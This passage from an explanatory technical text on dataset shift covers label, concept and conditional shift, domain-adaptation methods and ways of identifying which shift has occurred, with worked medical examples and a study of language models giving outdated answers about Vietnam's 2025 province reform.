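Class frequencies may also change differently from group to group. In an example from *A generalized approach to label shift*, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people in the source have a disease, compared with 50% and 10% in the target. If the two groups are equally large, 30% of people have the disease in both domains, so a method that uses only the overall frequencies would make no correction.

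The remedy is to apply the correction within each group z, multiplying each probability by P_t(y|z)/P_s(y|z) and rescaling. If the source model gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, the corrected chance is 60% for an older patient and 31% for a younger one. This is valid if, at a given age, sick people have the same symptoms in both domains and so do healthy people. The paper estimates the new frequencies with a version of EM in which a regression model links them to age or other chosen inputs. In a case study with the MIMIC database of medical records, this method was more accurate than those for ordinary label shift, particularly when the overall frequencies had not changed.

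Labels can also be numbers, such as the size of an insurance claim. Tasche extends EM to labels of any kind by replacing the sums with integrals, and proves that no round moves the mixture further from the target's input distribution. But a close match does not guarantee the right label distribution. In one of Tasche's examples, the label follows a normal distribution in the source and the input has only two possible values. The first value accounts for 16% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs. From three different starting guesses, the method matched the 40% almost perfectly after 25 to 52 rounds, but it arrived at three clearly different label distributions.

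This is a more extreme form of the problem of diseases A and B, with two input values and infinitely many possible labels. Tasche suggests starting from the source label distribution, which is a natural choice, but the data cannot confirm it.

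## Concept shift: the same input gets a different label

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift both rely on a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X). In a pure concept shift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not, so these methods make no correction. In the earlier example, the share of positive tests stayed at 26% when doctors adopted a stricter definition of the disease. The importance weights are therefore all 1, and the label-shift methods still estimate that 20% of people are sick, although the true figure is now 15%.

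### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog", as in the earlier example, does not change the pictures, so we cannot detect the swap from unlabelled pictures, however many we have. Any classifier's error rates with and without the swap add up to 100%, so in at least one of the two cases it does no better than a coin flip.

Estimating a classifier's accuracy is no easier. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even if we know the source distribution and the target's input distribution exactly, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P_t(Y|X). Assuming covariate shift or label shift is enough if the source data meet the conditions given earlier, but assuming concept shift is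 not, because it doesn't specify how P(Y|X) has changed.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate target accuracy. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy. The share of target inputs above the same threshold is then the estimate. On several image and text collections, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. In a pure concept shift, however, the share above the threshold stays the same, so the method returns the source accuracy whatever the new labels are.

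Many tools for monitoring models can miss concept shift. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that work without labels look for changes in P(X) and assume that P(Y|X) often changes at the same time. They therefore miss a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that they also raise many false alarms, because they react to changes in the inputs that make no difference to the classifier.

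We therefore need either some target labels or outside knowledge of the change. A few labels can be enough if we know which cases to label. Under the stricter definition of the disease, a clinic that checks 100 people with positive tests will find about 50 sick instead of 69, a difference of about four standard errors. If it checks 100 people at random, it will find that the classifier's error rate has risen from 10% to about 15%, a difference of less than two standard errors. Alternatively, a clinic that knows the new definition and has the necessary measurements on file can relabel its old cases and retrain the model.

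### Changed definitions

The simplest cause of concept shift is a change in what the label means, as in the earlier example of countries classifying tomatoes differently. Medicine has many examples. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes how the official definition of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, changed from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3. Sepsis-2 relied on signs of inflammation and Sepsis-3 on signs of organ dysfunction, so some patients with the same measurements received a different label. Hospitals recorded COVID-19 as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome until April 2020, when it received its own code in ICD-10, an international list of diagnostic codes.

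*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) measures how much worse a model performs when it is trained on one definition of a disease and judged by another. It compares two labels for the same people, a diagnosis on their medical record and a laboratory result. The researchers trained a model on each label and used it to pick the 10% of participants to test. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with positive laboratory results for diabetes than the models trained on laboratory results, 23% fewer for kidney problems and 29% fewer for anaemia. They were still useful. For anaemia, the model trained on recorded diagnoses needed 15 tests to find each case, compared with 11 for the model trained on laboratory results and 33 for random testing.

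Labels made under an old definition can also help a model learn the new one. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) trained a model to assign diagnostic codes using records from both ICD-9 and its successor, ICD-10. Adding the ICD-9 records raised the F1 score for rare ICD-10 codes from 8.4 to 10.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model predicts. The old records probably helped because many diseases stayed the same when their codes changed.

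The same switch causes a different kind of shift if the codes are inputs. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt commercial models for predicting sepsis, some of which used diagnostic codes as inputs. The AUC of these models fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over time, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Retraining without the codes reduced the drop by 0.15. New codes among the inputs change P(X), so a monitor could have detected them without labels.

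If the reason for a change is known, redefining the outcome may remove it. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) found a change in records of poor kidney function after the formula for estimating kidney function changed between 2017 and 2018. The researchers combined six separately recorded outcomes into one, and the new formula did not affect the combined outcome. The original problem is closer to a concept shift, since a patient with the same kidneys could now have a different recorded outcome, but the researchers call it a label shift because P(Y) had changed.

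### Changed facts

The correct label can also change because the world has changed. For a language model that answers questions, the question is the input and the correct answer is the label. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a fact as drifted, for a given model, if the correct answer now differs from the one when the model's training data ended. It also separates wrong answers that used to be right from those that were never right. Only the first kind suggests that the model learned an old rule correctly.

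On 1 July 2025, a reform in Vietnam changed thousands of such answers by reducing the country's 63 provinces to 34 and abolishing its districts. The correct answer to "Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in?" changed from Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu to Ho Chi Minh City. Lam and Anh (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 language models questions of this kind. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 models gave only the new province in at least half of their answers, which was the paper's criterion for knowing the reform.

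Many of these 20 models still gave the old answer by default. When the question had no date, 14 of them named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. When the question began "as of" a date after the reform, six of the 20 named only the new province every time, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did so only 20% of the time. The models had learned both rules, and the undated question did not make clear which one applied.

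A question that names an abolished district could be read as asking about the old map, so Lam and Anh also asked about communes by their current names, without mentioning a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, so the original wording may explain their earlier answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

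The position of the date mattered too. With step-by-step reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before the question), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

Models also give outdated answers on subjects other than Vietnamese addresses. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) summarises tests with evolveQA, a 2025 set of questions based on dated reports from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. Models often gave an outdated answer in their own words even when they could pick the current one from a list.

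### Missing inputs

A concept shift can occur even if neither the definitions nor the underlying rule has changed, because the inputs leave out something that matters. Suppose that X=1 means a patient has a fever and Y=1 means the patient has flu. Among patients with a fever, 80% have flu in winter and 40% in summer, but the data do not record the season. The probability of flu given a fever is then an average over the seasons:

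P(Y=1 | X=1) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, z) P(z | X=1),

where z is the season. If the winter share among patients with a fever falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5:

| | Winter share among fever cases | Flu given fever, winter | Flu given fever, summer | Flu given fever, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Target | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 |

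This is a pure concept shift if fever is equally common in both domains. If we add the season to the inputs, P(Y|X) is the same in both domains and the change becomes a covariate shift. A model that uses both fever and season needs no correction. If we want a single probability for all patients with a fever, we can weight the winter cases by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the summer cases by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The weighted average is 0.5, which we can calculate without knowing whether any target patient has flu.

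Missing data can have the same effect. Suppose a clinic skips some disease tests at random and records them as negative. If it skips 50% of tests instead of 10%, the probability of disease after a recorded negative rises from 5% to 13%. Adding an input that shows whether the test took place removes the discrepancy, because the probability is 3% after a real negative and 20% after a skipped test at either skip rate. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that such indicators turn the problem into a covariate shift if the gaps are random or depend only on inputs that are always recorded. The indicators might not help if doctors skip tests for people who look healthy and don't record that reason.

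Often the missing variable affects both the input and the label. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show that a change in the distribution of such a variable can change all four factors at once, even if P(X,Y) stays the same for each value of the variable. In their simulation, Y rose with X within each domain, but a linear model trained on the pooled data predicted lower Y for higher X. Adding summaries of each domain's inputs, such as their mean, corrected the direction. Adding an observed variable related to the missing one improved the predictions further.

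### Is every concept shift a covariate shift?

The seasonal example suggests that we could turn any concept shift into a covariate shift by adding the right input. The philosopher Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, argues that if we define the inputs broadly enough to include the time and place of each observation, "all learning confronts the problem of covariate shift". This is trivially true, because we can always add an input that records whether a case comes from the source or the target. No value of the enlarged input then occurs in both domains, so P(Y|X) cannot differ between them.

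Such an input is useless for prediction because the source contains no cases marked "target", so we cannot learn from it how to label them. The photographs and cartoons discussed earlier pose the same problem. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* makes the related point that the size of a change in P(Y|X) is not well defined if the supports of the two domains do not match.

The same difficulty arises when the target domain is in the future, because we have no labelled examples from it. Corfield compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain time, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald observed before that time is both green and grue, so we cannot work out from the observations alone what colour to expect afterwards. We expect later emeralds to be green because of what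 we know about minerals.

Adding a variable is therefore useful only if its target values also occur in the source and, for each value, the labelling rule is the same in both domains. Season can meet these conditions because a year of source data covers both winter and summer. Country can meet them in the tomato example if the source has labels from both countries. A definition first used in the target period cannot meet them because no source labels follow it.

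We also have to know which variable is missing. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* notes that a changed mechanism, a hidden common cause and selection bias can all produce the same change in P(Y|X), but require different remedies. The fall from 0.6 to 0.5 could come from fewer winter cases or from a stricter definition of flu. If the season was recorded, we can distinguish these explanations with a few labelled target cases from each season, because a change in the seasonal mix alone would leave the seasonal rates at 0.8 and 0.4.

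### Drift over time

Changes over time may be sudden (a new law), gradual (slowly changing tastes) or recurring (the seasons). In *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, Webb, Lee and colleagues found a sudden change in Australian electricity data on 2 May 1997, when a trial market between states opened. They also found a weekly cycle in airline data, where weekdays differed greatly from weekends but the first two weeks differed little from each other. Both changes were mainly in the inputs, but the paper
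 uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution.

The usual way to detect a change in P(Y|X) is to track a model's error on recent labelled cases. This can be slow because, as *STUDD* (2021) notes, labels often arrive late or only for some cases, and sometimes never. Error can also stay the same when P(Y|X) changes. Suppose 10% of people have a disease unrelated to a test result, so a model predicts that everyone is healthy and is wrong 10% of the time. If the test later becomes informative, the model will still be wrong 10% of the time, although a better rule now exists. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) constructs a data stream in which error-based detectors miss the change for this reason.

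Comparing two periods directly can also miss changes. For example, comparing one full year with the next would miss a rule that changes with the seasons. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data streams can be designed to drift without triggering commonly used detectors.

After detecting a change, one can retrain on a window of recent cases. A short window adapts quickly but gives noisy estimates. With 50 labelled positive tests, the estimated probability of disease has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 tests. But after a sudden change, the 200-test window contains old cases until 200 new positive tests have arrived.

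In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat developed programs that adjust the window automatically. One shrinks it by 20% when accuracy falls or the learned rule suddenly becomes more complicated. Another stores old rules and tries them again when the context seems to have changed, which suits recurring drift.

No method can keep up with unlimited change. Widmer and Kubat give the example of a rule that switches at random, after every case, between labelling everything 1 and everything 0. They also cite a result by Helmbold and Long for two simple types of rule. To keep the error below ε, the probability that successive rules disagree on a random case can be at most a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of input dimensions. Halving the permitted error cuts the permitted drift to a quarter.

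Newer training data may not replace an old rule if the old examples remain. Lam and Anh tested 13 releases of Anthropic's Claude models. The four oldest did not know about the Vietnamese reform. The nine newer ones did, but when the question had no date, seven of them gave only the new province in at most 10% of their answers. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in about half of theirs. Lam and Anh suggest that the training data may still contain more text about the old provinces than about the new ones, though they did not examine it.

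Instead of retraining a model, developers can supply current documents with the question. In Lam and Anh's tests, seven small models that lacked information about the reform answered 71–98% of questions correctly when given a passage written after it. When the models received both old and new passages, 14–30% of their answers were outdated, and adding dates to the passages reduced this by at most 4 percentage points.

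## Conditional shift: the classes keep their frequencies but look different

In a pure conditional shift, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays the same. For example, when a hospital that confirms its diagnoses by biopsy buys a new scanner, the scans look different but each disease is as common as before. The change can differ from class to class, as when night makes street lamps look brighter and pedestrians look darker. Unlike a pure concept shift, a conditional shift can usually be detected from unlabelled inputs, but many different changes in the classes can produce the same input distribution.

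### Many explanations for the same inputs

In the disease example, a new variant lowered the test's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, and the share of positive tests fell from 26% to 20%. Suppose a clinic sees this fall and knows that 20% of people are still sick. If a is the new sensitivity and b the new false alarm rate, then

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and its solutions range from a perfect test to one that misses every case:

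| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Positive tests | Probability of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.025 | 20% | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 0 |

Under conditional shift, we know the proportion of each class in the target domain and have to find out what its inputs look like, which is the reverse of the problem under label shift. Any division of the target inputs into groups of the right sizes fits the known proportions, and more unlabelled data will not narrow the choice. A method therefore has to restrict how the classes can change.

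### Moving and stretching each class

The 2013 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, assumes a location-scale shift, which moves and stretches each class. For a single input variable, a source case with input x and label y turns into a target case with the same label and the input

x_new = a(y)x + b(y).

Suppose x is the brightness of a spot on a scan. In the source, healthy patients' readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sick patients' readings follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The hospital then starts using a dye that diseased tissue absorbs more strongly, which adds 1 to healthy patients' readings and doubles sick patients' readings. If 20% of patients are sick in both domains, the best rule in the source is to predict disease above 2.35, which is wrong 1.7% of the time. In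 the target, the same rule is wrong 7.1% of the time, while a threshold of 3.9 would be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

To find the new threshold without target labels, we can work as follows:

1. Choose trial values of a(y) and b(y) for each class.
2. Apply them to the labelled source inputs.
3. Compare the transformed inputs, ignoring their labels, with the target inputs.
4. Adjust the trial values until the two sets are as similar as possible.
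5. Train a classifier on the transformed inputs and their original labels.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two distributions using the same measure as kernel mean matching. The measure doesn't require estimating either distribution, so the method can handle inputs with many variables.

A perfect match does not have to be the right one. It only guarantees that, at every x,

Σ_y [P_new(y) P_new(x|y) − P_t(y) P_t(x|y)] = 0,

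where "new" refers to the transformed source. The differences in the brackets could cancel across classes. The identifiability theorem rules this out with a condition of linear independence: the difference for one class must not be a weighted sum of the differences for the others, unless they are all zero. Every bracket must then be zero, which means that each class has the right frequency and the right distribution.

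The condition fails in a simple case. Let two equally common classes, A and B, have normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and 2. If they swap places, the changes in the two classes cancel at every x, so the inputs look exactly as before, but the source rule's error rate rises from 2.3% to 97.7%. Even without a swap, the target inputs can fit two different explanations. If A moves from −2 to −1.5 and B stays at 2, the inputs look the same as if A had moved to 2 and B to −1.5.

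Unequal class frequencies can show which hump belongs to which class. If P(Y) is fixed and 30% of cases belong to A, the smaller of the two humps must be A. Different shapes can also help, since moving and stretching a bell curve can't make it lopsided. But the condition involves the unknown distributions P_t(x|y), so nobody can check it fully from unlabelled data.

### When the class frequencies change too

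Zhang and colleagues also consider generalised target shift, in which P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change. The matching procedure then gives each source case a weight that depends on its label, in addition to moving and stretching it. This brings back some of the ambiguity. If A makes up 30% of the source, the larger hump in the target could now be A, because A may have grown to 70%.

Moving and stretching may also describe some input variables well and others badly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore looks for a few weighted sums of the input variables whose distributions within each class either match across the two domains or match after moving and stretching. The first kind are called conditional invariant components, and the second are called conditional transferable components. The method penalises large movements, which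 favours leaving A and B roughly where they were over swapping them.

The earlier method of domain invariant projection looks instead for components whose overall distribution is the same in both domains. Gong and colleagues show how this goes wrong with two classes and two features. The share of class 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The first feature keeps its distribution within each class, while the second moves class 1's mean from 3 to 4. The table gives the measured mismatch between source and target:

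| | First feature (invariant within classes) | Second feature (not invariant) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall distributions | 0.0772 | 0.0238 |
| After weighting the source classes | 0.0002 | 0.0644 |

Without weights, the second feature looks more stable because the movement of class 1 partly offsets the change in frequencies. In simulations with a source share of 0.5, the error of domain invariant projection, which is unweighted, grew as the target share moved away from 0.5, while the weighted method's error stayed low. For small changes in frequency, the unweighted method did slightly better because it had no weights to estimate.

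If the class frequencies stay the same and the changes in the classes do not cancel out, matching the overall distributions is enough to match the classes as well. Gong and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare when the label causes the input. They also prove that a good overall match gives a weaker guarantee as the changes get closer to cancelling.

They tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of object from four collections, and on WiFi signals that reveal a device's position in a building. For the signals, a prediction counted as correct within 3 metres. Averaged over the tasks in each group, the accuracies in per cent were:

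| | No adaptation | Domain invariant projection | Moving and stretching all variables | Transferable components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (9 tasks) | 44.8 | 53.9 | 49.1 | 55.9 |
| WiFi at different times (3 tasks) | 74.8 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
| WiFi with different devices (3 tasks) | 52.6 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 85.6 |

The gain was largest when the device changed, the case where a location-scale shift is most plausible because devices differ in how strongly they register a signal. Class frequencies barely changed in these data, so the results provide little evidence about the weights. The WiFi tests also used a small part of the target data to tune the methods.

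### Matching representations

Neural networks made a more flexible approach possible. In domain-adversarial training, one network turns inputs into features Z, and a classifier learns to predict the source labels from them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish source features from target features, while the first learns to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart. The hope is that a classifier that works on the source will also work on the target if the two sets of features look alike.

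Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample with one input variable. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. Predicting 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct in both domains. Adding 1 to each source input and subtracting 1 from each target input makes the feature distributions identical, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but label 1 is then in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier that uses these features is wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

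Each class here is as common in the target domain as in the source, so this is a pure conditional shift. Zhao and colleagues show that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, the distance between the feature distributions, and the difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Training reduces the first two terms but can increase the third, which nobody can measure without target labels.

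If the class frequencies differ, matching the features makes some error unavoidable. For two classes, Zhao and colleagues prove that

source error + target error ≥ ½ [d(P_s(Y), P_t(Y)) − d(P_s(Z), P_t(Z))]²,

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. When the features match perfectly, the second distance is zero. If the share of sick people rises from 20% to 50%, the bound is then 0.037 with the divergence measured in bits.

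A simpler calculation gives a much stronger limit in this case. A classifier that receives identically distributed features predicts disease equally often in both domains. If it predicts disease for 20% of people, at least 30% of the target population must be sick people it misses. If it predicts disease for 50%, at least 30% of the source population must be healthy people who get false alarms. Whatever the share, the two error rates add up to at least 0.30. Equal class frequencies remove this limit, but matching can still fail, as the interval example shows.

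In experiments with three digit datasets, target accuracy rose for about the first ten rounds of domain-adversarial training and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to differences in digit frequencies between domains, though misaligned classes could also contribute.

Also requiring each class to match separately does not solve the problem. In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) prove that if the class frequencies differ and the classes' feature distributions are linearly independent, no features can match both overall and class by class, because combining the same class distributions in different proportions gives a different overall distribution. Liu and colleagues (2021) reach the related conclusion that under a pure label shift, forcing the features to match overall makes P(Y|Z) differ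 between the domains, so the training creates a concept shift.

### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, drop the overall match and keep the match within classes. Features Z satisfy generalised label shift if

P_s(Z|Y) = P_t(Z|Y).

This is ordinary label shift with features in place of inputs. Two collections of digits may differ in every pixel and still have similar outlines for each digit. The assumption is compatible with a perfect classifier, because a feature that equals the true label has the same distribution within each class regardless of the class frequencies. Tasche also examines the definition for numerical labels.

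If the condition holds, a classifier's source and target errors add up to at most twice its highest error rate on any source class. A classifier that misclassifies at most 5% of each source class therefore has a combined error of at most 10%, however much the class frequencies change.

A feature that is the same for every input satisfies the condition but carries no information about the label. This loss of information is central to *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026), which deals with disasters that differ in both the share of damaged buildings and how the damage looks. The paper measures the loss by the uncertainty about the target label that remains once the features are known.

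Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for suitable features by weighting each source case by P_t(y)/P_s(y) and training the discriminator on the weighted source. They estimate the weights during training with the confusion-matrix method for label shift. A weighted match is necessary for generalised label shift but not sufficient. They prove that it is sufficient if each class's features occupy a separate region and that region is the same in both domains. The second part of this condition excludes by assumption the swap of A and B, which would also pass the weighted match.

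The weights made a large difference when class frequencies differed between the domains. For the "reduced" rows below, the researchers kept only 30% of the source cases from half of the classes. VisDA is a collection of computer-generated and real images.

| Accuracy (%) | No adaptation | Unweighted matching | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
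| Digits, reduced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, reduced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |

On 100 further digit tasks with various class frequencies, the weighted version beat the unweighted one every time. But these figures use the best target accuracy reached during training, which a developer could not identify without target labels. In the RLSbench tests, Garg and colleagues found that a weighted method of this kind often failed to beat a model trained only on the source. It also did much worse than existing methods combined with the two corrections the group proposed.

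### Relevant and irrelevant changes

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GeSS*, a set of benchmarks from physics, chemistry and materials science, split conditional shift in two. They divide the input into a part X_c that carries all the information about the label and a remainder X_i that adds none once X_c is known. Then

P(X|Y) = P(X_c|Y) P(X_i|X_c).

A C-conditional shift changes the first factor, and an I-conditional shift changes the second. Their examples come from simulated particle collisions, where a model uses the tracks in a detector to decide whether a particular decay took place. For the C-conditional shift, they trained on decays with nearly straight tracks and tested on decays with more curved tracks. For the I-conditional shift, they raised the number of background collisions from 10 to 50 or 90.

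The I-conditional shift is also a covariate shift. P(Y|X) depends only on X_c, and neither P(Y) nor P(X_c|Y) has changed, so P(Y|X) stays the same. The model has to find the same tracks in more clutter. More strongly curved tracks, by contrast, can change the label probabilities for a given track.

The table shows the accuracy of one type of network on the target, in per cent. All the models trained without adaptation scored between 95% and 98% on the source.

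| | 50 background collisions | 90 background collisions | Decay into three muons | Decay into two muons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.7 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 87.2 | 80.7 | 68.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepCoral | 87.0 | 79.0 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 target labels | 87.6 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 77.0 |

Domain-adversarial training helped with the curved tracks, where it slightly outperformed fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled target cases, but did not help with the background. A second type of network showed the same pattern. Zou and colleagues conclude that adaptation works best when the geometry of the relevant part changes. The evidence for this is narrow, since DeepCoral, which also matches features, gained less than one point on the curved tracks. Domain-adversarial training also lowered source accuracy for the decay into three muons from 97% to 81%.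 The researchers chose each method's settings using labelled target data.

### Several source domains

Labelled data from more than one source can show which features are stable. If a feature has the same distribution within each class at five hospitals, it probably does at a sixth, although this is not guaranteed. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses such features to guard against "label-flipping features", whose correlation with a class has opposite signs in source and target. For example, one hospital might put a mark mostly on scans of sick patients, while another puts the same mark mostly on scans of healthy ones.

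The method matches the learned features jointly with the stable ones. In the example of A and B, suppose a second measurement is usually high for A and low for B in every hospital. If the classes swap places on the first measurement, that measurement looks unchanged on its own. But unlabelled data are enough to detect the swap, because high values of the second measurement now accompany values of the first near 2 instead of −2.

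Stable features can also help identify a bad classifier. If a classifier based on them is wrong on at most 5% of target cases, and a second classifier disagrees with it on 30%, the second must be wrong on at least 25%. Wu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the target error of other methods, likewise without using target labels. Using only stable features is often too cautious, because it discards features that vary between the sources but would be useful in the target.

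*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that several sources can make the target's joint distribution identifiable from unlabelled inputs, even when the shift is not location-scale. It assumes that domains differ in only a few respects, so a small set of mixture weights can describe each changing distribution. The changes must also be linearly independent, as in the 2013 theorem, so that each has a distinguishable effect on the inputs.

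## Finding out which shift has occurred

Suppose that half the tests at a clinic are now positive, up from 26% in the source. The disease may have spread (a label shift), or the clinic may be selecting patients by test result (a covariate shift). The test results have the same distribution in both cases, so they cannot settle the question, however many there are. Yet the two explanations imply different things about the patients:

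| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are sick | 50% | 36% |
| Probability of disease after a positive test | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Probability of disease after a negative test | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Correction to the source probabilities | Multiply the odds by 4 | None |

Neither label shift nor covariate shift is a safe default assumption. The clinic might treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 0.8 and examine everyone else further. Of 1,000 patients, 500 test positive. If the clinic wrongly assumes label shift, it treats all 500, including 154 healthy people rather than the 50 it expected. If it wrongly assumes covariate shift, it treats none of them immediately, although 450 are sick. The two mistakes also increase logarithmic loss by similar amounts. Failing to correct the probabilities under label shift adds 0.092 nats per patient, and correcting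 them under covariate shift adds 0.102.

The same problem arises with medical images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that a new scanner can change a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in the frequency of disease. If the scanner is the cause, correcting for label shift may make the model's probabilities much worse.

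### What target labels add

A few confirmed diagnoses can distinguish the two explanations. Among 50 patients with positive tests, about 45 will be sick under the label shift and about 35 under the covariate shift, a difference of roughly three standard errors. Patients with negative tests are less informative, because about 5 in 50 would be sick under the label shift and 1 or 2 under the covariate shift.

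How the clinic chooses these patients determines which factor it can estimate. If it picks them at random from those with a given test result, it can estimate P(Y|X), even if it checks more positive than negative results. It cannot estimate P(X|Y) directly from the same sample. If it checked only positive results, for instance, every confirmed case would have a positive test, and the test would seem to detect every sick patient. A random sample of all patients avoids this problem but needs more diagnoses.

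Finding 45 sick patients would be strong evidence against covariate shift, but it would not establish label shift, because the test's sensitivity or false alarm rate might also have changed. To identify the type of shift, we have to examine each factor separately.

### Testing each distribution separately

DetectShift, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, tests five hypotheses: that P(X,Y), P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) are each the same in source and target. It measures each change by a KL divergence, which it estimates from labelled data in both domains:

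1. Pool the source and target cases, record which domain each came from, and split the pool into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training set, train one classifier to predict the domain from the input and label together, and another to predict it from the input alone.
3. Convert each classifier's odds into a density ratio, as in importance weighting. The average logarithm of this ratio over the target cases in the test set estimates KL(X,Y) or KL(X).
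4. Estimate KL(Y) by comparing how often each label occurs in the two domains.
5. Use the chain rule to obtain the other two divergences by subtraction: KL(Y|X) = KL(X,Y) − KL(X), and KL(X|Y) = KL(X,Y) − KL(Y).

A pure label shift makes KL(X|Y) zero, and a pure covariate shift makes KL(Y|X) zero. But estimates from samples will rarely be exactly zero, so the method needs a way to judge whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce.

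For P(X,Y), P(X) and P(Y), DetectShift uses a permutation test. It randomly reassigns the names "source" and "target" among the test cases and recalculates the divergence, typically 100 times. If source and target have the same distribution, the real assignment is equivalent to a random one, so its divergence should not be unusually large. With 100 reassignments, the p-value is the share of the 101 divergences, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

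To test whether P(X|Y) differs between the domains, the method shuffles the domain names only among cases with the same label. If sick patients have the same distribution of inputs in both domains, shuffling their domain names should not systematically change the result. Numeric labels must first be grouped into ranges, which makes the test approximate.

Shuffling within groups does not work for P(Y|X) if the inputs are images or long lists of measurements, because hardly any two cases share an input. Maia Polo and colleagues instead train a model of P(Y|X) on labelled cases from both domains. They replace each target label in the test set with a random draw from this model and recalculate the divergence. If P(Y|X) has not changed and the model is accurate, the real labels should look like another set of random draws.

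This gives a weaker guarantee. For the other four hypotheses, the probability of a false alarm at the 5% level is at most 5% if the labels are categories. For P(Y|X), the bound is 5% plus the average total variation distance between the true distribution of all the test labels and the model's estimate of it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Small errors add up across many cases. If each of 1,000 target cases has a true probability of 0.50 and the model puts it at 0.51, the distance is about 0.25, so the bound is about 30%. The actual false alarm rate may be much lower, but a significant result for P(Y|X) is still less reliable than one for P(X|Y).

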